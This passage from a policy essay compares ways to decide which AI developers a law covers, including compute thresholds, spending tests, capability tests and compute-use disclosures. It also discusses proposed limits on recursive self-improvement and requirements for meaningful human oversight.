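The random descriptions are a useful check on cheating. Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30 of the projects that the company says don't improve capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute were going to research that does improve capabilities, the chance of drawing none of it would be only about 4 percent (0.9^30). If only 2 percent were, the draw would miss it more than half the time. Even when such a project is drawn, someone still has to recognise that it improves capabilities.

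Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 20 percent for research might be using 26. They worry most about companies using chips outside the reported total or labeling capability research as something else. They also acknowledge that capability research is hard to separate precisely from other work, since some safety research makes models more capable.

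The disclosure would track the pace of development but reveal little about how dangerous any one model is. It also needs another trigger to determine which companies must report. It looks promising as a duty for large developers because it would give regulators the research compute figures they lack. Dean and Larsen would first put it in the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, and later move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports.

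### Limits on AI that builds AI

California's November recommendations would go beyond disclosure and let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Such a cap would attach to how a company develops its models. Of the four invented companies, only the large laboratory is likely to come close to working this way.

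If "without human input" is taken literally, a company could easily avoid it by having one employee approve each design. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that members of both parties released shortly before 4 December, has more flexible wording. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the federal AI centre require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". An official would then have to decide what counts as meaningful.

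The logs that Dean and Larsen propose could make that decision less arbitrary, because they would record which agent started each research job. A regulator could ask what share of the large training runs began without a person deciding to start them. OpenAI and Anthropic already compare agents' hours with employees' hours, but that measures how much work the agents did, not who chose it.

The SAFE draft would also let the centre make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to frontier development. Compute is the easiest of those inputs to measure, so the law could end up limiting compute even though it no longer uses compute as the trigger. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. At twice the old pace of progress, those 18 months would bring as much change as three years used to.

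### Which companies each trigger covers

| Trigger | Large laboratory | Distiller | Agent firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, as in the three states | No | No | No | Yes |
| 10^25 for large developers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | No | No | Yes, in the lowest tier |
| Measured hacking ability | Yes | Yes, if someone tests it | Only if the test covers whole agents | No |
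| $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yes | No | No | No |
| California initiative | Yes | No | No | Arguable |
| Rules on particular uses | Only for uses it sells | Only for uses it sells | Yes, if they cover hacking tools | Yes, for lending |
| Published division of compute | Yes | No | Inside its provider's figures | Only if rented chips count |
| Baseline standards for all AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

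California's current threshold covers only the bank, whose model is the least dangerous of the four. This is partly due to the choice of examples, since a real laboratory with $20 billion to spend may well have trained a model above 10^26, which would bring it under the law.

Whether the initiative covers the bank depends on what counts as an "AI-enabled" service. The bank has one training run above 10^26 and would be covered if it met one more condition. If a current account that comes with an AI assistant counts, the bank easily meets the condition of $500 million in revenue from such services. The agent firm has that much revenue too, but it isn't covered because it doesn't control the model it rents.

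Only California's recommended baseline standards would cover all four companies. They would also cover a tutoring-app company with three employees. The recommendations include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and if the tests were thorough, they would burden start-ups far more than the threshold Sacks attacked. The state could avoid that by setting very light standards for small companies, but it would need another trigger to decide which companies count as small.

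### The case for keeping a compute threshold

The compute threshold looks better when compared with the alternatives. Critics often object that it misses small models with dangerous abilities, such as the distiller's. Entity-based rules, which use revenue, spending or staff, miss the distiller too. A capability test can find the distiller's model, but only if someone tests many small models, nearly all of them harmless. The distiller is therefore a reason to supplement a compute threshold rather than replace it with an entity-based rule.

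The simplicity of a compute threshold is valuable, especially to companies that the law doesn't cover. A start-up that trains a model with 10^22 operations knows it has used one ten-thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26, without needing a lawyer, an auditor or a test of biological knowledge. Under a capability definition, it might have to evaluate its model just to show that it has no duties. Companies that pass the compute threshold will also know it, because a training run that large is so expensive.

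The operation count is also hard to dispute. Every alternative depends on a phrase that lawyers could argue about for years, such as "AI-related" spending, "capabilities" research or "meaningful" oversight. A regulator with access to the training logs can check an operation count, and an error of 20 percent matters only for models close to the threshold. Outsiders have guessed badly about Anthropic's models because they lack access to the records, but requiring developers to report their totals could solve that.

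A compute threshold can also apply before there is a model to test, and it covers a secretive laboratory with no customers, which a revenue test would miss. Ball opposes compute thresholds for any rule that imposes costs on developers, but accepted them for the limited purpose of getting the largest companies to talk to the government.

These arguments support keeping a threshold somewhere in the law, but they don't show that 10^26 is the right number or that compute should be the only criterion for what the law covers. The large laboratory would still escape a simple rule, and knowing exactly where the threshold is doesn't help the public if the model worth testing is below it.

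Legislators can combine tests. Joining them with "and", as the July FRONTIER text does in its upper tiers, exempts more companies with each added test, while joining them with "or" covers more. Suppose a law applied to any large developer with a model trained using more than 10^25 operations, or to any company that had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. The laboratory would meet both tests, so the law would still cover it if a more efficient training method took it below the compute threshold. The law would also cover the bank, but the bank could rebut the presumption, as the EU allows, by showing that its assistant is less capable than free models.

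A law that applies to any company meeting at least one of several criteria would cover additional harmless companies, perhaps including the carmaker. This is tolerable if the first duties are light, such as telling the regulator about a training run and handing over basic test results, and if only bad results lead to anything expensive. The distiller and the agent firm would still need their own rules. One could require a cheap test of a model's hacking ability before anyone publishes its weights, which would cover the distiller. Another could regulate the sale of break-in tools, which would cover the agent firm, and the company that rents it the model could have duties too.
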